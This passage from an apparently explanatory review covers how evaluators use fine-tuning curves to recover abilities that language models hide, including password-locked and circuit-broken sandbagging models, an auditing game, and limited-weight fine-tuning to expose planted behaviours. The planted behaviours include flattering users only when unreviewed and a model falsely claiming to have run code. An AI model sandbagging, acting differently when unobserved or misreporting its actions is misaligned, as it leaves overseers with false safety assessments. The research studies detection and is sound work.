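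The starting score matters so much because it affects how many correct solutions the model trains on. If 1% of solutions are correct, a round of 640 contains about six correct ones, which make up a tenth of the 64 the model trains on. The next round starts from a better model. If only one solution in 10,000 is correct, about 94% of rounds contain no correct solution, and in those rounds the model trains on 64 wrong ones chosen at random.

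Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre demonstrations helped a great deal because it raised the starting score, although such demonstrations limit the result when used alone. A curve for this kind of training should include graded attempts as well as demonstrations in the budget.

### Locks that are harder to open

Fine-tuning may remove these locks easily because it also created them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models (18 million weights) that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to short strings of numbers. They locked some by fine-tuning and trained others in the locked state from the beginning. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, although the total was still small.

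In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) deliberately made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, a kind of training that changes a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Without the password, a circuit-broken model's internal activity differs from the activity that would lead to a good answer. They compared three ways to recover the hidden ability: better prompts, fine-tuning, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs without changing its weights.

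On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining methods works better than using one alone, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator can use it.

Later results make fine-tuning look less dependable. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, for fine-tuning, the spread over five runs. "Instruct" is the version of Mistral that its developer trained to follow instructions, and "base" is the version before that training.

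| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39 ± 12 | 21 ± 11 | 55 ± 5 | 34 ± 11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 ± 17 | 18 ± 4 | 58 ± 2 | 29 ± 11 |

On the ordinary locked models, both simple prompts beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned other models on four demonstrations. If they used as few here, the poor fine-tuning result fits the earlier finding that multiple-choice questions need hundreds of examples. Either way, a fine-tuned score below the score from a good prompt is a clear sign that the procedure is failing. Evaluators can only notice this if they have also tried several prompts without fine-tuning.

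The same researchers also tested models that had been told to do badly, with no change to their weights. When they fully fine-tuned one of these, Qwen3-32B, on four MMLU questions, it averaged 77% on a school science test over five runs, with a spread of 32 points. A single run with so few training questions could therefore have been misleading.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found a sharper contrast between the two kinds of lock. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. (A figure above 100% means that the fine-tuned model beat its score with the password.) When they added circuit-breaking to a small locked model, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. With the password, that model still scored within 0.04 of the original, so the ability was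 still there. An evaluator without the password could easily have mistaken the low result for a lack of ability.

Le and colleagues also partly revised the earlier conclusion about steering. Earlier attempts had added a fixed amount to the model's internal activity. Le and colleagues instead set one component of that activity to the value it has when the model answers well, which recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two of the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. On a circuit-broken model from the same study, the method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the method recovered only 35% of the gap once they required coherent answers.

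### A blind test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. A real evaluator doesn't know this and has limited time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic simulated that situation. Sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

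A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. It also gave some of the harmless models odd habits to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming. It first had 160 person-hours without training the models, then another 80 in which it could fine-tune them on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude.

| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
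|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A 70-billion-weight Llama that imitated an 8-billion one on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | The same large Llama, underperforming only on hacking challenges | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages while reasoning | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Yew | A harmless small Llama, padded with layers that did nothing | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

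The blue team judged one of five models correctly without training and two of five with it. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Prompting had misled it badly, because some prompts raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of the sandbagging ones.

Fine-tuning recovered abilities far better than these verdicts suggest. For each task, the blue team trained the model for many passes on one transcript of Claude solving a problem, then kept the version with the best test result, which inflates the scores somewhat. Still, one transcript brought Cedar above its password score on the tasks where it underperformed, including a hard multiple-choice science test on which models reason in writing before they answer. MMLU had needed hundreds of single-letter answers, so the success with one full transcript supports the idea that the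 information in each example matters.

The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking challenges. When the researchers did this after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raises it by only 13. So more than half of the gain came from something other than the ability the red team had hidden. It may have been skill that the original model also failed to show, or something newly learned.

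Harmless models improved too, so the blue team struggled to tell them apart from the others. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test from a single example. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning game it had trained on.

Training on examples from a different task was much less reliable. Cedar, which underperformed broadly, gained 17 points on hacking challenges after training on one science question. Oak gained nothing on those challenges from training on the other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from one area usually unlocked the others, but their models were locked in all of those areas. A model that underperforms on one narrow task may need demonstrations of that task.

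Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers fine-tune on the task itself. This suits an elicitation curve, which can be measured without knowing why a model did badly at first. However, the game had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, so it can't give a reliable success rate for any method.

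### Whether natural abilities are as easy to recover

An ability that researchers have hidden may be easier to recover than one that a model fails to show for some natural reason. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, answering well if the password is there and badly if not, and training only has to break that rule. The model has also practised the good answers during locking, which probably makes them easier to recover. With a natural failure, the model may never have had such practice, and whether the ability appears may depend on the prompt in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that recovering such an ability could take many more examples, and consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate hiding.

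A model might also influence its own training, which these experiments don't test.

The test is therefore more useful for rejecting a procedure than for approving one. If a procedure can't unlock a password-locked model, evaluators have little reason to trust a low curve it produces on another model. If it succeeds, the test may have been easy, so evaluators should still try much more fine-tuning than it took to unlock the locked model.

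## Telling an existing ability from a newly taught one

Even when a training procedure can unlock a hidden ability, the shape of a curve doesn't directly show what the model could do before fine-tuning. Model A reaches 0.45 with eight examples, while model B needs between 128 and 512. This may be because A could already do much of the task and B had to learn it. But a score can also rise early because the model learned from a few examples how to format its answers or use a trick that works on the test, and it can rise late because the learning rate was too low.

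Donoway and colleagues use excess description length, which measures how much information a model takes from the training examples, to tell elicitation from teaching. Eliciting an ability should take far fewer bits than teaching one. An evaluator can calculate it from the losses that ordinary training software records.

### Excess description length step by step

Before the model trains on an example, it assigns some probability $p$ to the correct answer. Encoding that answer takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, one with a probability of 1/8 takes three, and one with a probability near 1 takes almost none. This number is the usual training loss, except that software tends to report the loss in natural-logarithm units. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

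Donoway and colleagues explain why this counts as information with a story about two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer the model expects takes a short message and a surprising one takes a long message. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the second answer in a code based on the updated model. After $n$ answers, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although Alice never sent any weights. The total length of the messages is

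$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is question $i$, $y_i$ is its answer, and $p_{i-1}$ is the model's prediction after training on the first $i-1$ examples. MDL stands for minimum description length.

Some of those bits taught the model nothing that helps with new questions. Even the finished model will be unsure of some answers, and on held-out questions it has an average loss of $L^*$ bits. Sending $n$ new answers with the finished model would therefore still cost $nL^*$ bits. Subtracting that gives the excess description length:

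$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L^*).$$

On a graph of loss against the number of examples, the first sum is the area under the falling loss curve, and $nL^*$ is the area of a rectangle of width $n$ and height $L^*$. Subtracting the rectangle leaves the EDL, which is the area between the curve and the level $L^*$. The EDL differs from the area under the performance curve, which is an average score. Only the first pass over the examples counts towards the sum, but training can continue for more passes, and $L^*$ comes from the model at the end of training.

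Suppose the evaluator trains models A and B on five examples, one at a time, and records each model's loss on each answer just before training on it.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Sum | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 9.5 − 5 × 1.3 = 3.0 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 14.4 | 2.7 | 14.4 − 5 × 2.7 = 0.9 |

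B has the smaller EDL because it has hardly learned anything yet. A small EDL is therefore evidence of an existing ability only if the model has also improved a lot. The next table extends the example to larger training sets, using invented losses and linear interpolation between them.

| Examples | 5 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: final test loss | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
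| A: EDL in bits | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 25 |
| A: EDL per example | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B: final test loss | 2.70 | 2.40 | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| B: EDL in bits | 1 | 6 | 46 | 270 | 654 |
| B: EDL per example | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

If fine-tuning elicits an existing ability, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows, because each extra example adds less. If fine-tuning teaches a new ability, they expect EDL per example to rise for a while before it falls. A follows the elicitation pattern, and B follows the teaching pattern.

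They also divide total EDL by the size of the improvement. A needed 25 bits to cut its loss by 1.9 bits per question, a ratio of about 13. B needed 654 bits to cut its loss by 2.1, a ratio of about 310. The ratio is roughly the number of examples the model would have gone through if its loss had stayed at its starting value and then dropped straight to its final value.

### What simple cases predict about the curve

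Donoway and colleagues work through several artificial cases in which they know exactly what there is to learn.

If the answers are random, EDL is about zero. A coin flip takes one bit to encode both before and after training, so the two terms cancel. Memorising doesn't change this, because EDL scores each answer before the model trains on it. An evaluator can use this as a check by shuffling the answers among the questions and training again. If EDL is then clearly above zero, the model is learning something other than which answer belongs to which question, perhaps the answer format.

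A single example can be enough if the model only has to identify which of several known rules applies. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose it assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which gives a different answer. The first correct answer then takes three bits to encode and identifies the right rule, so later answers take no more bits. EDL therefore stays at three bits from the first example through the thousandth.

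A single answer gives the model limited information, though. If a question has four equally likely options, its answer provides two bits, so a model that has to choose among sixteen equally likely rules needs at least two examples. This agrees with the finding that password-locked models needed far more examples when trained on answer letters than when trained on full solutions.

A task made up of many separate facts behaves differently. Suppose there are $K$ facts, each example shows one of them at random, and the model learns a fact by seeing it once. A question about an unknown fact costs $\Delta$ bits more than one about a known fact. After $n$ examples, the model has seen a share of about $1 - e^{-n/K}$ of the facts. The extra cost along the way adds up to about $K\Delta(1 - e^{-n/K})$, and new questions still have an average extra cost of $\Delta e^{-n/K}$. Subtracting $n$ times the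 second quantity from the first gives

$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 facts and $\Delta = 2$, EDL is about 1 bit after 10 examples, 53 after 100 and 200 after 1,000. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per fact, or 179 examples here, when the model knows roughly 83% of the facts. The average loss still falls fastest at the start, because early examples nearly always show a new fact. The score rises late when each question depends on several facts. If every question needs five of the 100 facts, the model can answer about 0.1% of questions after 30 examples, 10% after 100 and 77% after 300. A curve that stays flat and then climbs may therefore mean that the model was learning all along but at first knew too few facts to answer whole questions.

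Learning the answer format can produce an early jump. If the test expects "The answer is X", the model will learn the wording from a few examples, and its loss will drop quickly even if it knows nothing about the subject. On a four-option test, a model that used to reply in unusable sentences can go from 0 to about 25% just by learning to reply with a letter. EDL per example may then fall at first, which looks like elicitation, and rise as the model starts to learn the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens in the answer, or making the format clear before measurement starts, for example with solved examples in the prompt. If a better prompt raises A from 0.20 to 0.45 without any training, the early part of the curve mostly reflected learning the format.

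EDL is also an average over the whole test. A rule that lowers the loss by two bits on 5% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.1 bits. If those questions are the dangerous ones, an evaluator should calculate EDL for them separately.

### How training choices change the result

EDL depends on the training algorithm, the model, and the data. Donoway and colleagues consider the dependence on the algorithm reasonable, since some procedures extract information from examples more efficiently than others, but it makes comparisons fragile.

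Batch size can have a large effect on EDL. Each example counts at the loss the model had before training on any example in its batch. If the evaluator trains A on a single batch of 32 and repeats it until the test loss reaches 1.2, each of the 32 answers counts as 3.0 bits, for a sum of 96. EDL is then 96 − 32 × 1.2, or about 58 bits, compared with 5 bits when A trained on one example at a time. The first batches need to be very small if the evaluator wants to detect an ability that two or three examples can bring out.

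A learning rate that starts near zero and rises gradually has a similar effect, because the model barely changes while it trains on its first examples. If A stayed at 3.0 bits for 50 examples before it began to learn, those examples alone would add about 95 bits. A rate so low that the model never learns gives an EDL near zero, the same as for random answers. Donoway and colleagues advise holding the algorithm fixed in comparisons. Since the best learning rate can differ between models, it seems better to use the same procedure to search for each model's settings than to give every model the same settings.

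EDL from a single run is also noisy. The uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so it is large with only five. Too many passes over the data can make EDL negative, if the final model predicts new answers worse than it did during the first pass. The theory covers only training on example answers, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning.

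### Evidence from real models

Donoway and colleagues briefly report experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple stories. EDL followed the patterns they expected, and shuffling the answers brought it close to zero. In the most persuasive experiment, they taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before measuring how much information it needed for a related task. This changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and lowered the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because they changed the model's prior knowledge themselves, this result is better evidence than a comparison between models that differ in many ways.

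*Bits That Count* reports the same contrast across a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level of performance. The paper's controlled experiments also link this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

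Another way to limit information is to let training change only a few weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed half of the performance gap in the best case. A hundred 32-bit numbers hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 characters of plain text. That seems too little to contain a substantial new skill, so most of what training recovered was probably in the model already. Recovery followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained weights grew, across several task formats and model families. The paper describes the approach only as a possible way to separate elicitation from teaching.

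The difference is smaller for individual facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model for 20 epochs on the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having a latent trace of the fact if at least one was correct. Such a trace is unlikely to be a lucky guess, since the full list has 18,961 terms. During training, they recorded when the model first gave each identifier correctly as its top answer.

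| | Latent trace | No latent trace |
|---|---|---|
| Highest learning rate, share of facts per epoch | 21.1% (epoch 2) | 9.7% (epoch 4) |
| Average time to learn a fact | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Share learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

Traces remained the strongest predictor of learning speed after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi accounted for how often the terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature. The model also learned facts with traces faster when it had sampled them correctly more often.

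But all 800 facts were in the training data, so these figures measure how fast the model memorised what it was shown. To test it on facts it hadn't been shown, the researchers trained it on 400 terms from a list of gene functions and withheld another 400. The model learned to produce only 5.8% of the withheld facts it had previously got wrong, although it was more likely to produce those with latent traces. Training on some identifiers evidently does little to bring out the others. In a test of isolated facts, a steep curve on the training material may reflect weak traces, ordinary memorisation or both, so researchers need held-out facts to measure what training can bring out without supplying it.

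### Limiting how many weights can change

The amount of training needed can also reveal a behaviour that a model rarely shows. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on obvious examples of an unwanted behaviour, letting only a random fraction of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should pick it up with fewer weights than one that doesn't. This tests what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Almost any large model can write an angry reply, for example, but some do so far more readily.

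A typical run lasts 100 steps, and a language model grades the behaviour every few steps. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so the researchers divide the score from training each fraction of the trainable weights by the score from training all of them for the same number of steps. They then repeat the measurement on control models, which they believe lack the behaviour, or on control datasets, which contain other behaviours they don't believe the model has.

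The researchers first trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the instructions said that nobody would review the answers. For example, one copy flattered users by accepting bad arguments, and another left out obvious risks. Each copy had a control that always behaved well. Ten prompting tricks, with 100 answers per trick from each model, did not distinguish the copies from their controls. Limited fine-tuning on 450 examples distinguished each copy from its control, usually most clearly when 3% to 10% of the weights could change.

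The comparison is useful only when an intermediate fraction of the weights is trainable. If the fraction is too small, neither model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, even the control can learn it from scratch within 100 steps, so both end up with similar scores. The useful range varies with the behaviour, and was 10% to 50% for the copy that left tasks unfinished. The researchers tested a range of fractions because a single one chosen in advance could miss the difference entirely.

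An ordinary elicitation curve has a similar useful range, because the gap between models at small, nonzero fine-tuning budgets is the best evidence of the ability each model had before fine-tuning.

Kane and colleagues also tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection other researchers built from Qwen3-14B with various hidden behaviours. This time, the fine-tuning examples were merely related to each hidden behaviour. For a model with a hidden dislike of AI regulation, the examples showed an assistant dismissing internal safety checks and arguing for fast releases. The method still separated the models from the original Qwen, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights could change. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, so these may have been easier cases.

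Two further tests used behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, tends to write as if it were distressed after several turns of conversation. Kane and colleagues trained it and two control models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, on 450 distressed replies to puzzles. With 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights, Gemma expressed about as much distress as with all of them, while neither control came close to the level it reached with its full adapter.

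They also compared distress with two behaviours that Gemma had no known tendency to show: answering in modern Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence. In this comparison, 5% was enough for distress, while the other two needed at least 25%. The figure for distress differed between the comparisons, which suggests that the exact fraction depends on details of the experiment and shouldn't be read as a fixed property of the model.

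The other model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights, false claims about running code reached 0.64 of their full-training level, while the other two behaviours stayed at 0.00. This matches the result of the much larger search. But the comparison covers only one model and three behaviours, and recommending drugs may take more training simply because safety training has discouraged it more strongly.

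Kane and colleagues are cautious about using this method in practice. They haven't measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. An auditor also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, and can't tell from a positive result which situations trigger that behaviour.

### When the examples teach the test

The main objection to all these methods is that the training examples may supply the knowledge the evaluator finds. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Researchers often test unlearning by fine-tuning the model a little and checking whether the knowledge comes back. If it does, they conclude that the model never lost it. An evaluator makes the same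 inference from a steep elicitation curve.

Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model answered 64.4% of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9% after. Fine-tuning it on five examples from the material it was supposed to keep raised its score to 62.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so hidden knowledge seems by far the best explanation for such a large jump.

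But Feng and colleagues also found gains where there could be no hidden knowledge. They used a set of questions about 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the questions existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other authors rose substantially, although facts about one invented author shouldn't reveal facts about another. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the questions. Practice with the multiple-choice format may also have contributed.

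The way an evaluator scores the answers also affects how much ability fine-tuning seems to restore. When Feng and colleagues took the most probable answer letter as the model's answer, fine-tuning restored much of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. When they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead, accuracy recovered less, particularly with one of the two unlearning methods. If an early rise appears only in the letter scores, an evaluator should suspect that the model learned the answer format before concluding that it already knew the subject.

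Even a prompt can supply information. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 tokens, chosen by an optimisation program to make a model answer correctly, can hold about 1,500 bits. They estimate that the correct answers behind a score of 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions take roughly 1,430 bits. The string could therefore hold the answers, though this doesn't prove that it does, especially if the program worked from only a few questions. To show that a prompt can carry answers, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, and optimised a prompt against that model. The same prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

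They propose that evaluators limit and report the amount of information a test puts into the model, which they call an injection budget. EDL is a natural candidate for measuring it. Model A's 25 bits can specify only about twelve answers to four-option questions, so A can't have learned a 1,000-question test answer by answer. But 25 bits are plenty for a shortcut such as choosing the longest option. EDL also leaves out information in the questions, because Bob has those from the start. If the training questions state useful facts, a model might learn from them without increasing the EDL.

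Control models can show whether the examples teach a model to do well on the test. If a model that lacks the ability improves as much as A does on the same examples, the examples probably account for A's gain. Training on another subject in the same format shows how much the format alone contributes. Suppose an evaluator combines the two methods, the control also starts at 0.20, and the models score as follows after fine-tuning on 32 examples.

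| | Examples on the tested subject | Examples on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Control model | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The control gains 0.08 from examples unrelated to the subject, so learning the format or a shortcut adds about that much. Examples on the subject add only another 0.02, which suggests that the control learns very little from them. A gains 0.32, which is 0.22 more than the control's total gain. A also gains more than the control from the unrelated examples, which can't have taught it the subject. Most of A's improvement therefore seems to come from an ability it already had.

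This conclusion depends on the control learning about as fast as A in general. If A is better at learning from examples, it may also be better at finding shortcuts. The evaluator can test this by training both models on a task that neither can do, and should be more cautious about the conclusion if A learns that task faster too. The best control would be a copy of A that had never been trained on the subject. Kane and colleagues could train such pairs for their planted behaviours, but for Gemma they had to use models from other developers, which differ from it in many other ways. When an ability was not planted, the evaluator may believe that the control lacks it because of a low score, but the control could have the same hidden ability.

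If training on unrelated examples improves a model's performance on a task, that is evidence that the model already had the ability, but a lack of improvement is weaker evidence that it didn't. In the sandbagging game, a model that underperformed only on hacking challenges did not improve on them after training on other tasks, even though it already had the ability.

All these checks become weaker as the training set grows. With 2,048 examples, a control could learn much of the subject, so a similar score for A and the control would no longer show that A had started without it. B made most of its gains after 128 examples. For B, the controls might show that the examples can teach the task, but they could not rule out that B already had part of the ability.

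## Finding where the curve levels off

An elicitation curve that rises and then flattens shows how good a model gets and roughly how much fine-tuning it needs to get there. Model A's curve clearly flattens, since its score rises from 0.55 at 128 examples to 0.56 at 512 and then stops rising. The exact budget at which a curve levels off depends on how "levels off" is defined.

### Two definitions of the saturation point

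The saturation point is the budget beyond which more fine-tuning adds almost nothing. An evaluator can define it as the smallest budget that reaches 95% of the top score, or as the smallest budget that reaches 95% of the gain over the zero-budget score. Both targets usually fall between two tested budgets, so the evaluator has to interpolate. If the target score $t$ lies between $f(b_1)$ and $f(b_2)$, interpolation on a logarithmic budget axis gives

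$$b = b_1\left(\frac{b_2}{b_1}\right)^{\frac{t - f(b_1)}{f(b_2) - f(b_1)}}.$$

For model A, both targets lie between the scores at 32 examples (0.52) and 128 examples (0.55).

| Definition | Target score | Share of the way from 0.52 to 0.55 | Saturation point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the top score | 0.95 × 0.56 = 0.532 | 0.40 | 32 × 4^0.40 ≈ 56 examples |
| 95% of the gain | 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.542 | 0.73 | 32 × 4^0.73 ≈ 88 examples |

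Interpolating on a linear axis would give 70 and 102 instead. The logarithmic axis suits budgets that grow by a constant ratio, but the evaluator should report which axis they used.

The two saturation points are imprecise. If A's score at 128 examples had been one standard error lower, at 0.534, they would have been about 105 and 196. This experiment can support little more than a rough estimate of around 100 examples.

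The gain is usually the better basis, because it measures what fine-tuning did. A model that starts at 0.54 and ends at 0.56 already has 96% of its top score before any training, so by the top-score definition its saturation point is zero. But a gain of only 0.02 is mostly noise, so the evaluator should also report the size of the gain. *SpiderNets* (2025), a study of image models that predict how much fear a picture causes, also uses 95% of the gain, but measures the gain up to the limit of a fitted curve instead of the highest observed score.

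### A curve that is still rising

The gain formula gives a saturation point of about 1,500 examples for model B. That number is meaningless, because the formula always returns a budget inside the tested range. The formula would have given about 450 if the evaluator had stopped testing B at 512 examples, and about 115 if they had stopped at 128.

B gained 0.12 between 512 and 2,048 examples, which is 22% of its total gain. It has no saturation point within the tested range, and the report should describe it as "still rising at 2,048 examples, by 0.12 over the last quadrupling".

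*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes real curves of this kind, from models trained to predict how different groups of people answer opinion surveys. Training on a quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the total improvement, but performance had not entirely levelled off even with the full dataset. B likewise had 78% of its gain after a quarter of its examples. Getting most of the gain early is therefore poor evidence that a curve has finished rising.

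### Fitting a formula to the scores

An evaluator can fit a formula to the scores to estimate a limit that the experiment didn't reach. In the formulas below, $L$ is the limit, $b$ is the budget and $s_0$ is the zero-budget score.

| Family | Formula | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a limit | $f(b) = L - a\,b^{-c}$ | $a$ is the gap to the limit at one example, and each doubling of the budget multiplies the gap by $2^{-c}$ |
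| Logistic | $f(b) = \dfrac{L}{1 + e^{-r(b-m)}}$ | $m$ is the budget at half the limit, and $r$ sets how abrupt the rise is |
| Sigmoid in log budget | $f(b) = s_0 + \dfrac{L - s_0}{1 + (m/b)^k}$ | $m$ is the budget at half the gain, and $k$ sets how steep the rise is |

The power law goes to minus infinity at zero budget, so it can't describe a model there. The logistic curve suits a rise within a narrow range of budgets. The sigmoid in log budget has the same S shape on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so it can describe a rise that spans budgets from 8 to 2,048 examples. At large budgets it behaves like a power law that approaches a limit.

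In research on older machine-learning methods, no single formula clearly fits learning curves best. Viering and Loog report that power laws with a limit often fit well, but in one comparison across 121 datasets, an exponential approach to the limit fitted best in 64 cases and the power law in 13. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers an explanation for both shapes. If a learner must master many separate situations that come up equally often, the share it has not yet mastered shrinks exponentially. If a few situations are common and most are rare, that share shrinks as a power law, because the rare ones take a long time to appear.

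With only six budgets, the evaluator should estimate as few parameters as possible. Fixing the sigmoid's $s_0$ at the measured zero-budget score leaves the limit $L$, the midpoint $m$ and the steepness $k$. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found it hard to fit all three at once, even with many more points. They paired every limit from 0.45 to 0.80, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 midpoints. They then fitted the steepness for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. In a small experiment, the evaluator can also use this kind of search to see every limit that fits about as well as the best one.

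The fit should use the plain score at each budget, averaged over seeds, and not the best score so far. The smallest budgets may need to be left out. Khatri and colleagues excluded the earliest part of training because it often departs from the later trend. *Decoding the decoder* (2026), a study of recovering speech from brain recordings, excluded the smallest of six dataset sizes for a similar reason. Dropping one point out of six removes a sixth of the data points, so it seems sensible to fit the curve both with and without it.

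### Why early scores don't determine the limit

When the budget is far below the midpoint, $(m/b)^k$ is much larger than 1, and the sigmoid reduces to

$$f(b) \approx s_0 + \frac{L - s_0}{m^k}\,b^k.$$

Early scores then depend on the limit and the midpoint only through the ratio $(L - s_0)/m^k$, so a high limit with a late midpoint gives almost the same early curve as a low limit with an early midpoint.

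For example, each row of the next table gives two possible limits for Model B, and the curves for both pass within 0.015 of every score used in the fit. That difference is about the standard error of a score on a 1,000-question test, so the evaluator has little reason to prefer one limit over the other.

| B's scores used | Two limits that fit | Fitted score at 2,048 | Examples needed for 95% of the gain |
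|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 128 examples | 0.60 and 1.00 | 0.58 and 0.85 | 2,100 and 10,000 |
| 8 to 512 examples | 0.70 and 1.00 | 0.68 and 0.84 | 1,500 and 12,000 |
| 8 to 2,048 examples | 0.76 and 0.83 | 0.73 and 0.75 | 2,300 and 5,500 |

The score at 2,048 examples greatly narrows the range for the limit, because the curve has begun to bend by then. Even so, B's saturation point could plausibly be 2,300 examples or 5,500.

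Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran into the same ambiguity in real training. They trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning, once on mathematics and once on mathematics plus code. They then fitted a sigmoid and a straight line, both in log compute, to the first 200 steps of each run. The straight line has no upper limit, but the two fits were often almost indistinguishable over those steps. When Cheng and colleagues extended both runs to nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off.

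### How well extrapolation has worked

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest test of such predictions, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) in total. They trained models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Every 100 steps, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted the sigmoid in the table above, with computing time as the budget.

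In this formula, $L$ alone sets the final level, while $m$ and $k$ set how quickly training approaches it. A different loss function or a larger batch could raise the final level, whereas the choice of how to normalise the rewards mostly affected speed, if it had any effect. A method that is ahead early in training may therefore have the lower final level.

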